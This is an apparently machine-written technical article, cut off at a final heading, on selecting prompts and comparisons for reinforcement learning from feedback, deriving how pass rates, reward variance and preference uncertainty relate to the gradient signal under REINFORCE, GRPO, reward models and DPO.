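# Choosing informative training data for reinforcement learning from feedback: selection criteria and the gradient signal they capture

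## Background: learning from feedback and what there is to choose

Reinforcement learning from feedback trains a model on judgements of its own output. A language model writes several responses to a prompt, a person or a program judges them, and a training step makes the better ones more probable. Developers use it after the model has learned from large amounts of text and, usually, from written demonstrations. One reason to go beyond demonstrations, according to Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

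A model learns more from some prompts and judgements than from others. If it already solves a problem every time, another correct solution adds little. If two answers are equally good, a person's choice between them is close to random. Judging, sampling answers and training all cost money, so developers try to pick the examples that will help most. They rank or sample the candidates by a number called the *selection criterion*. Most of the subject concerns which number to use and whether it works better than picking at random.

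### One prompt, eight answers

The *policy* is the model in training, viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, and a *rollout* is one response sampled from it. For example, the policy might generate eight rollouts for the prompt "How many positive divisors does 360 have?", three of which end in the correct answer, 24. A program compares each final answer with the key and returns a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The eight rollouts form a *group* of size G = 8. Their success rate, 3/8, estimates the *pass rate* p, the probability that the current policy's response to this prompt is correct. A training step then updates the model's parameters, and training continues with other prompts.

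Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, reduce most of the algorithms in use to this loop: sample prompts, generate responses, have crowd workers or a verification program label them good or bad, and fine-tune on the result. They add a warning that matters for selection. If neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer, no version of the loop makes progress. The update itself fits on one line:

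$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} Z_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

Here θ is the model's parameters, η is the learning rate, x is the prompt and y_i is the i-th response, to which the policy assigns probability π_θ(y_i | x). The *log-likelihood gradient*, ∇_θ log π_θ(y_i | x), is the direction in parameter space that makes the response more probable. The weight Z_i represents the feedback, so a positive weight makes the update favour the response and a negative one makes it disfavour the response. The algorithms differ mainly in how they set Z_i.

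### Direct scores: REINFORCE and GRPO

The oldest rule of this kind comes from Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. For a single response y with reward r, it changes the parameters by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where α is a step size and b is a baseline, a reference level that must not depend on the response. The name REINFORCE is an acronym for the parts of the formula ("REward Increment" and so on). Williams proved that the average of these updates follows the gradient of the expected reward, although any single one may point somewhere else. The difference r − b is the *advantage*, how much better the response scored than the baseline. With b = 0, only the three correct rollouts in the example move the parameters. With b = 3/8, taken from an earlier estimate of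 the pass rate, each correct rollout has weight 5/8 and each wrong one −3/8.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, takes its baseline from the group itself. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), needs a second network of about the policy's own size to predict rewards. GRPO uses the group average instead, and divides by the spread:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

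A_i is the advantage of rollout i, r_i is its reward, and mean and std are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the example, the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of about 1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77. If all eight rollouts were correct, or all eight wrong, every reward would equal the mean and every advantage would be zero. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) Such a *zero-variance group* takes as much compute to sample as any other but adds nothing to the reward-driven update.

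The full GRPO objective also averages over the tokens of each response, limits how far repeated updates on the same rollouts can move the policy, and subtracts a penalty for drifting from a reference model. In the *DeepSeekMath* runs, the policy took only one step per round of sampling, so the limit had no effect and the update was the weighted sum above together with the penalty term.

People can write checkers for only some tasks, mainly in mathematics and programming. Even for those tasks, the reward may come from a trained model instead. For example, the original GRPO experiments scored rollouts with a *reward model*, a network that gives each response a number.

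### Comparisons: the reward model and DPO

Suppose now that the question is which of the eight solutions explains itself best. No answer key settles that, and a person asked to rate clarity from 1 to 10 will struggle to be consistent. The usual remedy is to show two solutions and ask which is better. To turn such choices into scores, researchers mostly rely on a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

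$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers response y_1 to y_2 for prompt x, and r(x, y) is a hidden score for the quality of a response. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If y_1 scores higher by 1, the probability is 73%, and if it scores higher by 3, the probability is 95%. Because the probability depends only on the difference between the scores, adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it, so comparisons cannot determine the scores' absolute level.

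A reward model r_φ, with parameters φ, estimates this hidden quality. Developers usually build it from a pretrained language model by swapping the output layer for one that returns a single number. For each labelled pair, with y_w the preferred response and y_l the rejected one, training minimises

$$L_R = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

The difference inside the brackets is the *preference margin*. The loss is about 0.05 at a margin of 3 and about 3.05 at a margin of −3, where the reward model confidently ranks the pair in the wrong order. Once trained, the reward model replaces the checker, and the policy learns to maximize the reward model's score minus β times the policy's divergence from a reference policy, so a larger β penalizes divergence more heavily.

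Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. The policy that best solves the penalised problem has a known form, and turning that form around expresses the reward through the policy: it equals β times the log of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference policy's, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. That last term cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula takes a difference. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO):

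$$L_{DPO} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big), \qquad \rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{ref}(y\mid x)$$

Here ρ(y) is the ratio of the probabilities of y under the policy π_θ and the frozen reference policy π_ref, which is usually the model before this stage of training. The other symbols are as before. The bracket is again a preference margin, now computed from the policy's own probabilities. Standard DPO uses a fixed set of labelled pairs and draws no rollouts during training.

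### Three older fields that study choosing

Active learning is about choosing which examples to label. A learner starts with a few labelled examples and a large pool of unlabelled ones, picks some from the pool for a person to label, retrains and picks again. The aim is to reduce the work of labelling, since marking the individual sounds in one minute of recorded speech, for example, can take a linguist nearly seven hours. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2010) traces the field to Angluin's 1988 work on learners that construct their own queries, and the pool-based version to Lewis and Gale in 1994. Researchers moved to pools because people can't always label constructed queries. When Lang and Baum had a network generate handwritten characters for people to label, many of the images were unreadable hybrids. In one small demonstration, a classifier sorting newsgroup posts into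 baseball and hockey reached 81% accuracy after 30 labels chosen where it was least certain, compared with 73% after 30 chosen at random.

Bandit problems are about choosing which option to try while its value is still unknown. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) describes a gambler who faces several levers with unlisted odds and can learn the odds only by playing. On each pull, the gambler must choose between learning more about the levers (exploration) and playing the one that looks best so far (exploitation). Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, dates the study of these problems to a 1933 paper by Thompson, and medical trials were a large part of the motivation. *Multi-Armed Sampling Problem and the End of Exploration* (2025) credits Robbins (1952) with the modern formulation.

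The simplest strategy tries every lever for a while and then commits to the one that seems best. Its regret, the payout lost compared with always pulling the best lever, grows in proportion to T^(2/3) over T pulls, while the best strategies achieve T^(1/2). Over a million pulls, that is roughly 10,000 versus 1,000, ignoring constants. Better strategies keep exploring, but selectively. Upper-confidence methods pull the lever with the highest plausible payout, and Thompson sampling randomly draws a plausible payout for each lever and pulls the lever with the highest draw. In model training, the levers can be prompts and the payout the resulting improvement. The analogy is imperfect because the improvement from a prompt changes as the policy learns. The dueling bandit, a version of the problem that uses comparisons, is relevant to reward models.

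Curriculum learning concerns which data to train on at a given point in training. Elman proposed in 1993 that a network might learn a grammar better by starting small, a claim that Rohde and Plaut later disputed. *Curriculum Learning* (Bengio, Louradour and colleagues, 2009) defined a curriculum as a sequence of weightings of the training data in which no example's weight ever falls, the diversity of the mixture (its entropy) keeps rising, and the last stage is the full target distribution. In one of the paper's experiments, a network learned to recognise squares, circles and equilateral triangles before moving on to rectangles, ellipses and triangles in general. It did best when it spent half of the 256 permitted passes on the easy set. Researchers now use the term more loosely for any rule about which examples a model trains on at each stage, including rules that drop problems the policy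 has mastered, which the 2009 definition would exclude.

Bengio and colleagues noted both a link to active learning and a difference from it. An active learner usually looks for examples near the boundary between two classes, to locate the boundary quickly. Bengio and colleagues suggested looking for examples near the edge of what the learner can already do, and pushing that edge outwards.

### Labels, rollouts and update steps

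Training from feedback uses labels, rollouts and update steps. Labels are judgements made by people, who have to be paid. Rollouts take computing time to generate, one token after another, and update steps take computing time to calculate gradients and change the parameters. "Data efficiency" can refer to using less of any of the three, and a method that saves one may well use more of another.

In the divisor problem, for example, the eight rollouts contain 28 possible pairs, and a developer with a budget for two labels must choose two of them. Generating 32 rollouts instead would offer 496 pairs, probably including better ones, but would take four times as much sampling compute. That may be a good trade if labels are expensive. With a checker, there are no labels to save, so the resource to save is compute. Discarding a zero-variance group before the update avoids computing its gradients,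 but its rollouts have already been generated.

*DeepSeekMath* had about 144,000 training questions and sampled 64 responses to each one it used, so a single pass over the whole set would take about 9.2 million rollouts. Estimating every question's pass rate from only eight rollouts each would take another 1.15 million before the first training step. In contrast, DPO on an existing dataset needs no new responses or labels, so selection can save only training steps, though it might also improve the final model.

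Choosing which comparisons to label is therefore a different problem from choosing prompts with checkable answers. The developer must rank comparisons before seeing any labels, so the criterion is a prediction of what a person will say and how much the answer will help. Once collected, a label stays valid through later rounds of training, at least as a record of that person's choice. For a prompt with a checkable answer, the developer can sample responses and check them, so the criterion can be a measurement. That measurement requires rollouts, and it goes out of date because each update changes the policy it describes.

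Both problems arise when people label responses from a policy that is still training. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that most systems build their queries from behaviour the policy generated for its own training. Sampling specifically for informative queries would mean trying behaviour that may be bad but teaches the reward model something, which is the same trade-off between exploration and exploitation as in a bandit problem.

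### Uncertainty that more data removes, and uncertainty that it does not

Many criteria favour examples about which the model is uncertain, but the kind of uncertainty matters. Suppose you flip an unfamiliar coin four times and get two heads. Your best guess for the chance of heads on the next flip is 50%, partly because coins are random and partly because you know little about this one. After a thousand flips with 500 heads, your best guess is still 50%, but now you know the coin well. Uncertainty about the coin's bias is *reducible* (epistemic) because more flips would shrink it, while the randomness of the next flip is *irreducible* (aleatoric).

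If every bias is equally likely at the start, about 14% of the variance in your prediction of the next flip comes from not knowing the bias after the four flips, and about 0.1% after the thousand. The prediction is 50% both times, so a criterion based only on the prediction would rate the two coins equally worth flipping. Each additional flip also helps less than the last. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that the error in an estimate of the bias shrinks with the square root of the number of flips, so halving it takes four times as many.

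People sometimes really do disagree about which of two solutions is better. Buying a hundred labels for such a pair would measure the split very precisely but do little else. Kaufmann and colleagues accordingly describe the main idea of active learning as quickly reducing epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data can reduce, while also considering whether the chosen examples represent the rest.

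Hüllermeier and Waegeman, in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), equate epistemic uncertainty with the reducible part of uncertainty, and much of the field has followed. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) objects that some ignorance remains after any amount of data from the same source but disappears with a single observation from another source. Preference data can easily have this problem. If the better solution in every available pair is also the longer one, no number of labels will show whether people are rewarding quality or length. A pair with a short, good solution and a long, bad one would begin to show which. Picking the most uncertain pairs from the pool cannot help if the pool contains no pair of this kind.

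The distinction between reducible and irreducible uncertainty works differently for rollouts. More samples of the divisor problem would give a better estimate of its pass rate p, so uncertainty about p is reducible in the ordinary sense. The next rollout would still be unpredictable, but that randomness comes from the policy, which training can change. A person's indifference between two answers is mostly noise to a reward model, whereas a policy that sometimes solves a problem and sometimes fails provides the contrast between responses that GRPO needs. For rewards of 0 and 1, the size of this contrast is the *reward variance* p(1 − p).

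## How much one example can move the model

Most selection criteria for checkable rewards are based on the gradient for a single prompt. The derivation below covers only the reward-driven part of the update.

### The gradient for one prompt

Suppose training should raise a prompt's pass rate p as fast as possible. The pass rate is the total probability that the policy puts on correct responses, so its gradient is the sum of the gradients of their probabilities. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the log-likelihood gradient. Adding up over the correct responses gives

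$$\nabla_\theta\, p = p\, g_1$$

where g₁ is the average log-likelihood gradient of a correct response. Let g₀ be the same average for incorrect responses. The two are linked, because the probabilities of all responses must add up to 1 and the policy can make some responses likelier only by making others less likely. The average log-likelihood gradient over all responses is therefore zero:

$$p\, g_1 + (1-p)\, g_0 = 0$$

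(This is also why a baseline leaves the average REINFORCE update unchanged.) Solving for g₀ gives g₁ − g₀ = g₁/(1 − p), and substituting that into the first line gives

$$\nabla_\theta\, p = p(1-p)\,(g_1 - g_0)$$

*Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) uses the same identity to analyse how training algorithms divide effort between easy and hard prompts. The identity's first factor is the reward variance, and its second is the difference between the direction that favours correct responses and the direction that favours incorrect ones.

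That difference has a simple meaning. The log-odds of success are log(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at a pass rate of 50% and about −3.9 at 2%. Their derivative with respect to p is 1/(p(1 − p)), so multiplying by ∇p cancels the variance:

$$\nabla_\theta \log\frac{p}{1-p} = g_1 - g_0$$

g₁ − g₀ measures how strongly the parameters affect the log-odds of success, and p(1 − p) converts a change in log-odds into a change in the pass rate. Increasing the log-odds by 0.1 raises a 50% pass rate to 52.5%, but a 2% pass rate only to 2.2%.

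In practice, training estimates these expected averages from only G rollouts. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives the resulting updates, which have the same form but use observed averages. In the divisor problem, with three correct rollouts out of eight, subtracting the group average from each reward gives an update of 3/8 × 5/8 ≈ 0.23 times the difference between the average gradient of the three correct solutions and that of the five wrong ones. Because each rollout's reward is included in its own baseline, the average update is only (G − 1)/G times ∇p, here 7/8. The leave-one-out method, RLOO, corrects this by comparing each rollout's reward with the average reward of the others.

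### What GRPO's division changes

GRPO also divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation. With a large group, this is close to √(p(1 − p)), so the average update becomes

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\,(g_1-g_0) = \sqrt{p(1-p)}\,(g_1-g_0)$$

*Goldilocks RL* (Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe, 2026) derives this factor and builds a selection method on it. In the divisor problem, the multiplier rises from 0.23 to 0.48.

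Relative to ∇p, the division gives more weight to very hard and very easy prompts, but their updates are still smaller than those for prompts of medium difficulty with the same g₁ − g₀. *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) makes the first comparison, expressing each algorithm's average update as a weight times ∇p. The weight is 1 for REINFORCE and 1/√(p(1 − p)) for GRPO. Because GRPO's weight grows without limit as the pass rate approaches 0 or 1, the paper describes GRPO as overemphasising problems that the policy has already solved. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting* describes GRPO as de-emphasising both hard and easy prompts, which is also correct, but for the absolute size of the update. For the same g₁ − g₀, the update for a prompt with a 2% pass rate is 28% of the size of the update for one at 50% under GRPO, and 8% without the division. With large groups, GRPO follows the gradient of 2 arcsin √p, while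 plain REINFORCE follows the gradient of p.

The weight can also be a design choice. The method in *SoftmaxGRPO* has a temperature τ and, in large groups, a weight of

$$\omega_\tau(p) \approx \frac{e^{1/\tau}-1}{1-p+p\,e^{1/\tau}}$$

With τ = 1, the weight falls from 1.72 for prompts the policy almost never solves to 0.63 for those it almost always solves. Weighting and selection are largely interchangeable, since drawing a prompt twice as often has the same average effect as doubling its weight. Choosing an algorithm therefore already implies a preference for some pass rates over others, and a selection criterion multiplies that preference.

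### Groups that contribute nothing

Since rollouts are independent, the probability of a zero-variance group, in which all G succeed or all fail, is

$$P(\text{zero variance}) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

The table gives this probability for groups of eight, next to the two factors derived above. The last column is the exact average of GRPO's multiplier over all possible such groups, with zero-variance groups counted as 0. The values for pass rates of 0.9 and 0.98 are the same as those for 0.1 and 0.02.

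| Pass rate p | p(1 − p) | √(p(1 − p)) | Zero-variance probability, G = 8 | GRPO's average multiplier, G = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.8% | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 43% | 0.21 |
| 0.02 | 0.0196 | 0.14 | 85% | 0.05 |

With eight rollouts, the square root overestimates the update from hard prompts. It predicts that a prompt with a 2% pass rate gets 28% of the update of a prompt at 50%, but the last column gives 11%, much closer to the 8% for undivided advantages. This happens because the pass rate observed in a group of eight is never 2%; for such a prompt it is usually 0, and otherwise nearly always 1/8. The weight relative to ∇p therefore never exceeds √(G − 1), about 2.6 for a group of eight, and the unlimited growth in the formula occurs only as groups become very large.

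The few mixed groups from such a prompt are useful. On average, a mixed group at a 2% pass rate has about 70% of the multiplier of one at 50%. But finding one takes about seven groups, or 54 rollouts, on average. Larger groups are mixed more often. With the 64 rollouts per question used for *DeepSeekMath*, the zero-variance probability at a 2% pass rate falls from 85% to 27%.

Mahrooghi and colleagues treat the smaller gradient and the frequent zero-variance groups as two independent reasons to avoid extreme pass rates. When advantages are not divided by the group's standard deviation, this counts the same loss twice. For group size G and pass rate p, the average observed variance over all groups is exactly (G − 1)/G times p(1 − p). That average includes the zero-variance groups, so the factor p(1 − p) already accounts for them. The zero-variance formula also shows how the signal is spread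 across groups. At a 2% pass rate, most groups produce no update, and the few others produce fairly large ones.

### Graded rewards and upper bounds

A reward model returns a range of scores, so there is no longer a pass rate. Let V be the average reward for a prompt. By the same argument as before, its gradient is the average of (r − V) times the log-likelihood gradient, in other words a covariance between the reward and the direction that makes a response likelier. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two spreads (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so

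$$\|\nabla_\theta V\| \le \mathrm{std}(r)\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\|^2}$$

where the double bars denote the length of a vector. If all responses to a prompt score about the same, the gradient is small. It makes no difference whether they are all excellent or all terrible.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a bound of this kind directly in terms of the network:

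$$\|\nabla_\theta V\| \le 6\,L\,\gamma\;\mathrm{std}(r)^{2/3}$$

Here L is the length of the output in tokens and γ is a worst-case measure of how sensitive the network's raw outputs are to its parameters. The theorem covers any reward between −1 and 1. It also extends to PPO, whose gradient equals ∇V at the start of each round of updates and stays close to it while the policy has not moved far. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument, with the same L and γ, gives a stronger bound, proportional to the standard deviation itself rather than to its 2/3 power.

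Experiments with GPT-2 and T5-base, two small language models, also tested whether the problem occurs in practice on seven text-generation datasets. In three of the datasets, many inputs had a low average reward and almost no spread in reward, because the pretrained model repeatedly produced the same kind of unsuitable output. Reinforcement learning had little effect on the average reward for these inputs. On NarrativeQA, a question-answering dataset, the correlation between an input's initial reward spread and the change in its average reward was 0.48 under reinforcement learning and 0.05 under supervised training.

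Poor exploration could also explain that result, since a policy that never samples a good answer has nothing to reinforce. To test this, Razin and colleagues built classification tasks with so few possible outputs that they could calculate the expected gradient exactly. They trained a model to spread its predictions over several labels and then, for some inputs, rewarded only a label outside that set. Even with exact gradients, reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward on those inputs in a reasonable time, whereas supervised training did so quickly. In a simplified linear model, they proved that the time needed grows at least as fast as 1/std² for reinforcement learning, but only as log(1/std) for supervised training. Ignoring constants, a standard deviation of 0.01 gives 10,000 for reinforcement learning and about 5 for supervised training.

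For 0/1 rewards, the gap comes from the factor p in the policy gradient, which the earlier derivation showed to be p g₁. Training on a correct demonstration follows a gradient like g₁ without that factor, because the demonstration supplies an answer that the policy would rarely have sampled. On NarrativeQA, raising the learning rate, the sampling temperature or the entropy bonus did not increase the training reward, but a short supervised phase did. After this phase, which used 1% of the labelled inputs and 40% of the usual supervised steps, reinforcement learning reached 96% of the reward it achieved after the full supervised phase.

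Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *LILO*, connect reward variance to improvement. They call it "learnability" and prioritise questions where it is high. For a small step with learning rate η along the gradient, the expected reward J rises by about η‖∇J‖². Their theorem then states that, for advantages measured from the average reward,

$$\|\nabla_\theta J\|^2 \le \mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\|^2 \cdot \mathrm{Var}(r)$$

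This is the square of the Cauchy–Schwarz bound. The theorem assumes that products of token-level gradients are uncorrelated with products of the corresponding advantages. This assumption is unnecessary when every token in a response shares one advantage, as in RLOO, because the result then follows from Cauchy–Schwarz. It is necessary for PPO, which estimates a separate advantage for each token.

All of these are upper bounds, so low variance rules out a large gradient but high variance does not guarantee one. The conclusion of *LILO* states that prioritising learnability maximises the expected improvement, which does not follow from the theorem. Foster and colleagues themselves give the counterexample of a prompt that asks the model how a coin has just landed. If the checker flips a new coin for every rollout, half of the answers are correct whatever the policy does. The variance is then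 at its maximum, 0.25, but g₁ − g₀ is zero because correct and incorrect answers have the same average log-likelihood gradient. If the correct answer is always heads, the gradient is nonzero, but the policy learns to answer "heads", which is no more useful. *RAGEN-2* (2026), which studies models acting over several steps in an environment, likewise bounds the task gradient by the square root of the reward variance and warns that random events in the environment raise the variance without adding signal.

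Real questions are rarely that extreme, but variance still leaves much unexplained. Foster and colleagues measured the correlation between reward variance and the squared gradient. For RLOO it was 0.15 on GSM8K (grade-school math problems) and 0.43 on MATH (competition problems), so a straight-line fit on variance would account for about 2% and 18% of the differences between questions. The correlations were higher for PPO, at 0.38 and 0.71. The remaining differences must come from g₁ − g₀ and sampling error, and a pass rate gives no information about either.

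### A lower bound and what it assumes

A lower bound would be more useful, because it would guarantee that prompts of intermediate difficulty provide signal. Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, offer one as the rationale for training on prompts with middling pass rates. They start from the penalised objective, expected reward minus β times the divergence from the initial policy. The policy that maximises it multiplies the initial probability of each response by e^{r/β} and rescales the results to add up to 1. For 0/1 rewards, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the initial policy to this optimal one, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, is exactly

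$$D_{KL}(\pi_{init}\,\|\,\pi^*) = \log\big(1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}\big) - \frac{p}{\beta}$$

and their proposition states that it is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), which is largest at p = 0.5.

The proof assumes that 1/β is much smaller than 1 and drops all terms of order 1/β³ and above, so the penalty must be strong enough to keep even the optimal policy close to the initial one. Without that assumption, the inequality can fail. At p = 0.5, the exact divergence is 0.120 for β = 1, below the supposed lower bound of 0.125. For β = 0.1, the divergence is 4.3 and the bound is 12.5. The exact divergence for β = 0.1 also peaks at a pass rate of about 10%, not 50%. The formula is therefore best read as an approximation for strong penalties.

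A second problem with how the proposition is used is that the divergence measures how far the optimal policy lies from the starting point, not how much one update improves the policy. Bae and colleagues still describe the result as a lower bound on expected improvement, and *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) states that bound explicitly, with the gain in expected reward on the left-hand side. The explicit bound cannot hold in general, because at p = 0.5 and β = 0.1 it would require the expected reward to rise by at least 12.5, when it can rise by at most 0.5. Bae and colleagues' filtering experiments have to be judged separately.

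*Restoring the Sweet Spot* also repeats the calculation with normalised rewards, as in GRPO. The leading term becomes 1/(2β²), which is the same for every pass rate p strictly between 0 and 1. But the paper notes that the absolute values of a group's GRPO advantages add up to 2G√(p(1 − p)), which depends on the pass rate. In the divisor problem this sum is 7.7, compared with 8 for a group with four successes and 5.3 for a group with one.

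### The average update and a single sampled one

*LILO* and *Goldilocks RL* appear to disagree about the gradient's size because they measure different things. In *LILO*, Foster and colleagues conclude that GRPO's normalisation makes the gradient's size independent of reward variance. In *Goldilocks RL*, Mahrooghi and colleagues derive a factor of √(p(1 − p)). The difference matters for anyone who ranks prompts by gradient size.

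Consider the update from one rollout, its advantage A times its log-likelihood gradient s. The average of its squared length has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|A s\|^2 = \|\mathbb{E}[A s]\|^2 + \text{scatter}$$

The first term on the right is the squared length of the average update, which is the gradient signal. The second is random variation around that average. Individual updates can be long and still cancel out when averaged if they point in all directions.

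Under GRPO with a known pass rate p, a correct rollout has a squared advantage of (1 − p)/p and occurs with probability p, while an incorrect one has p/(1 − p) and occurs with probability 1 − p. The average squared length of a rollout's advantage-weighted gradient is therefore (1 − p)m₁ + p m₀, where m₁ and m₀ are the average squared lengths of the log-likelihood gradients of correct and incorrect responses. If both equal m, the total is m at every pass rate. Foster and colleagues find this quantity to be independent of variance. The average update, however, still contains the factor √(p(1 − p)).

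| Advantage | Squared length of the average update | Average squared length of one sampled update |
|---|---|---|
| Reward minus average | p²(1 − p)² ‖g₁ − g₀‖² | p(1 − p) m |
| The same, divided by the standard deviation (GRPO) | p(1 − p) ‖g₁ − g₀‖² | m |

Suppose m is 100 and ‖g₁ − g₀‖² is 4. Under GRPO, a prompt with a 50% pass rate has a squared signal of 1, and a prompt with a 2% pass rate has 0.08. Averaging over eight rollouts reduces the scatter to about 12 in both cases, so the average squared length of the group's update is about 13.4 for the first prompt and 12.6 for the second. The two prompts look similar by gradient length, although the first has nearly 13 times the squared signal.

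The confusion can arise because the proof in *LILO* begins by replacing the squared length of an average with the average of squared lengths. This is valid for an upper bound because the average of squared lengths is never smaller, but a statement about that average need not hold for the squared length of the average. The measurements in *LILO* fit the square root better than independence. On MATH, the correlation between reward variance and the squared gradient was 0.38 with normalisation and 0.42 without it, though part of that could come from zero-variance groups, whose sampled gradients are zero under either rule. On GSM8K, the correlation with normalisation was 0.13 and not statistically significant.

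REINFORCE without a baseline is an even clearer case. If the policy solves a prompt every time, each rollout has a reward of 1 and its update moves the parameters, but the update is pure noise because its expected value is exactly zero.

In *Prompt Replay*, Baroian and Berger (2026) reuse prompts with pass rates near 50%, on the grounds that the expected squared gradient norm is proportional to p(1 − p). They subtract the average reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so their quantity is the upper right entry of the table, the squared length of a sampled update. The squared signal is proportional to p²(1 − p)². Both quantities peak at 50% and rank prompts the same way if everything else is equal, but the squared signal falls faster away from the peak. A prompt with a 2% pass rate has 8% of the squared update length of a prompt at 50%, and 0.6% of the squared signal.

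A better measure is the ratio of signal to scatter, which *SPEED-RL* (2025) uses to define how informative a prompt is. When the ratio is near zero, a single step brings almost no expected improvement. Dividing by the standard deviation shrinks or stretches signal and scatter alike, so for large groups the ratio is the same with and without GRPO's normalisation. When scatter dominates, the ratio for one rollout is approximately

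$$\frac{p(1-p)\,\|g_1-g_0\|^2}{m}$$

which gives a reason to use p(1 − p) as a selection criterion even where the average GRPO update contains only its square root. It still ranks prompts correctly only if ‖g₁ − g₀‖²/m is similar across them.

Everything so far concerns a prompt's effect on its own pass rate. A step on prompt i also changes the pass rate of another prompt, j. For undivided advantages, and to first order, the change is

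$$\Delta p_j \approx \eta\; p_i(1-p_i)\;p_j(1-p_j)\;(D_i\cdot D_j)$$

where D stands for g₁ − g₀ on each prompt and the dot product measures how well the two directions agree. If they are at right angles, training on i does nothing for j. If they point in opposite directions, j gets worse. According to *Don't Let Gains FADE*, prompts improve mostly through this kind of transfer. In its experiments on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, tasks that the policy never saw in training improved as much as those it trained on. A criterion based only on a prompt's own pass rate leaves the dot product out.

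### The gradient for one comparison

A reward model learns from labels, and its gradient looks similar at first. Take two responses, y₁ and y₂, and let q be the probability that the reward model assigns to a person preferring y₁. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, q = σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the scores. Let the label z be 1 if the person chooses y₁ and 0 otherwise. The log-likelihood of the label is

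$$\ell = z\log q + (1-z)\log(1-q)$$

The derivative of log σ(u) is 1 − σ(u), and the derivative of log(1 − σ(u)) is −σ(u). So the derivative of ℓ with respect to the score difference is 1 − q if z = 1 and −q if z = 0, or z − q in both cases. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\phi\, \ell = (z-q)\,(f_1-f_2)$$

where f₁ and f₂ are the gradients of the two scores with respect to the reward model's parameters φ. If the reward model is a weighted sum of features, they are simply the features of the two responses. The first factor is how far the label was from the prediction, and the second is how much the responses differ in ways the reward model can represent. Two nearly identical responses teach it almost nothing, whatever the label. (DPO's gradient has the same form, with β times the policy's log-likelihood gradients in place of the features.)

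Before anyone has labelled the pair, z is unknown, but the developer can average over the reward model's own prediction. With probability q the label is 1 and the squared error is (1 − q)², and with probability 1 − q it is 0 and the squared error is q². The average is q(1 − q)² + (1 − q)q² = q(1 − q), so

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\phi\, \ell\|^2 = q(1-q)\,\|f_1-f_2\|^2$$

For a reward model that is linear in its features, this is also the *Fisher information* in the label, summed over the parameters. Fisher information is a standard measure of how much information an observation is expected to provide about the parameters.

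The formula has the same shape as the one for prompts, but the average gradient behaves quite differently. Under the reward model's own beliefs, the average of z − q is zero. It expects the label to pull it one way or the other, with no net direction, so the whole of q(1 − q)‖f₁ − f₂‖² is scatter. A systematic update appears only when the prediction is wrong. If people actually prefer y₁ with probability q*, the average gradient is

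$$\mathbb{E}^*[\nabla_\phi\, \ell] = (q^*-q)\,(f_1-f_2)$$

Suppose the reward model predicts a 50% chance that people prefer y₁ in each of two pairs, so q(1 − q) = 0.25 for both. In the first pair, 95% of people prefer y₁, perhaps because y₂ contains an error that the reward model has missed. In the second, people are evenly split. The average gradient is 0.45 times the feature difference for the first pair and zero for the second.

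Low uncertainty is also weaker evidence of a small update for a reward model than for a policy. A pass rate p near 0 or 1 limits the policy's average update, for given sizes of the log-likelihood gradients, because p measures what the policy actually does, whereas q is only the reward model's prediction of what people prefer. If the reward model gives y₁ a 95% chance of being preferred and nearly everyone prefers y₂, the average gradient is close to 0.95 times the feature difference, almost twice the largest value possible at q = 0.5. Ranking examples by q(1 − q) therefore puts confident mistakes near the bottom, even though they produce the strongest corrections.

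Training also affects the two probabilities differently. As a policy learns to solve the divisor problem, p rises towards 1 and the variance disappears. As a reward model learns about a pair, however, q moves towards q*, which depends on the pair's labelers. If they are evenly divided, the pair's uncertainty, as measured by q(1 − q), will stay at its maximum however well the reward model predicts their choices.

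## What the criteria of active learning measure

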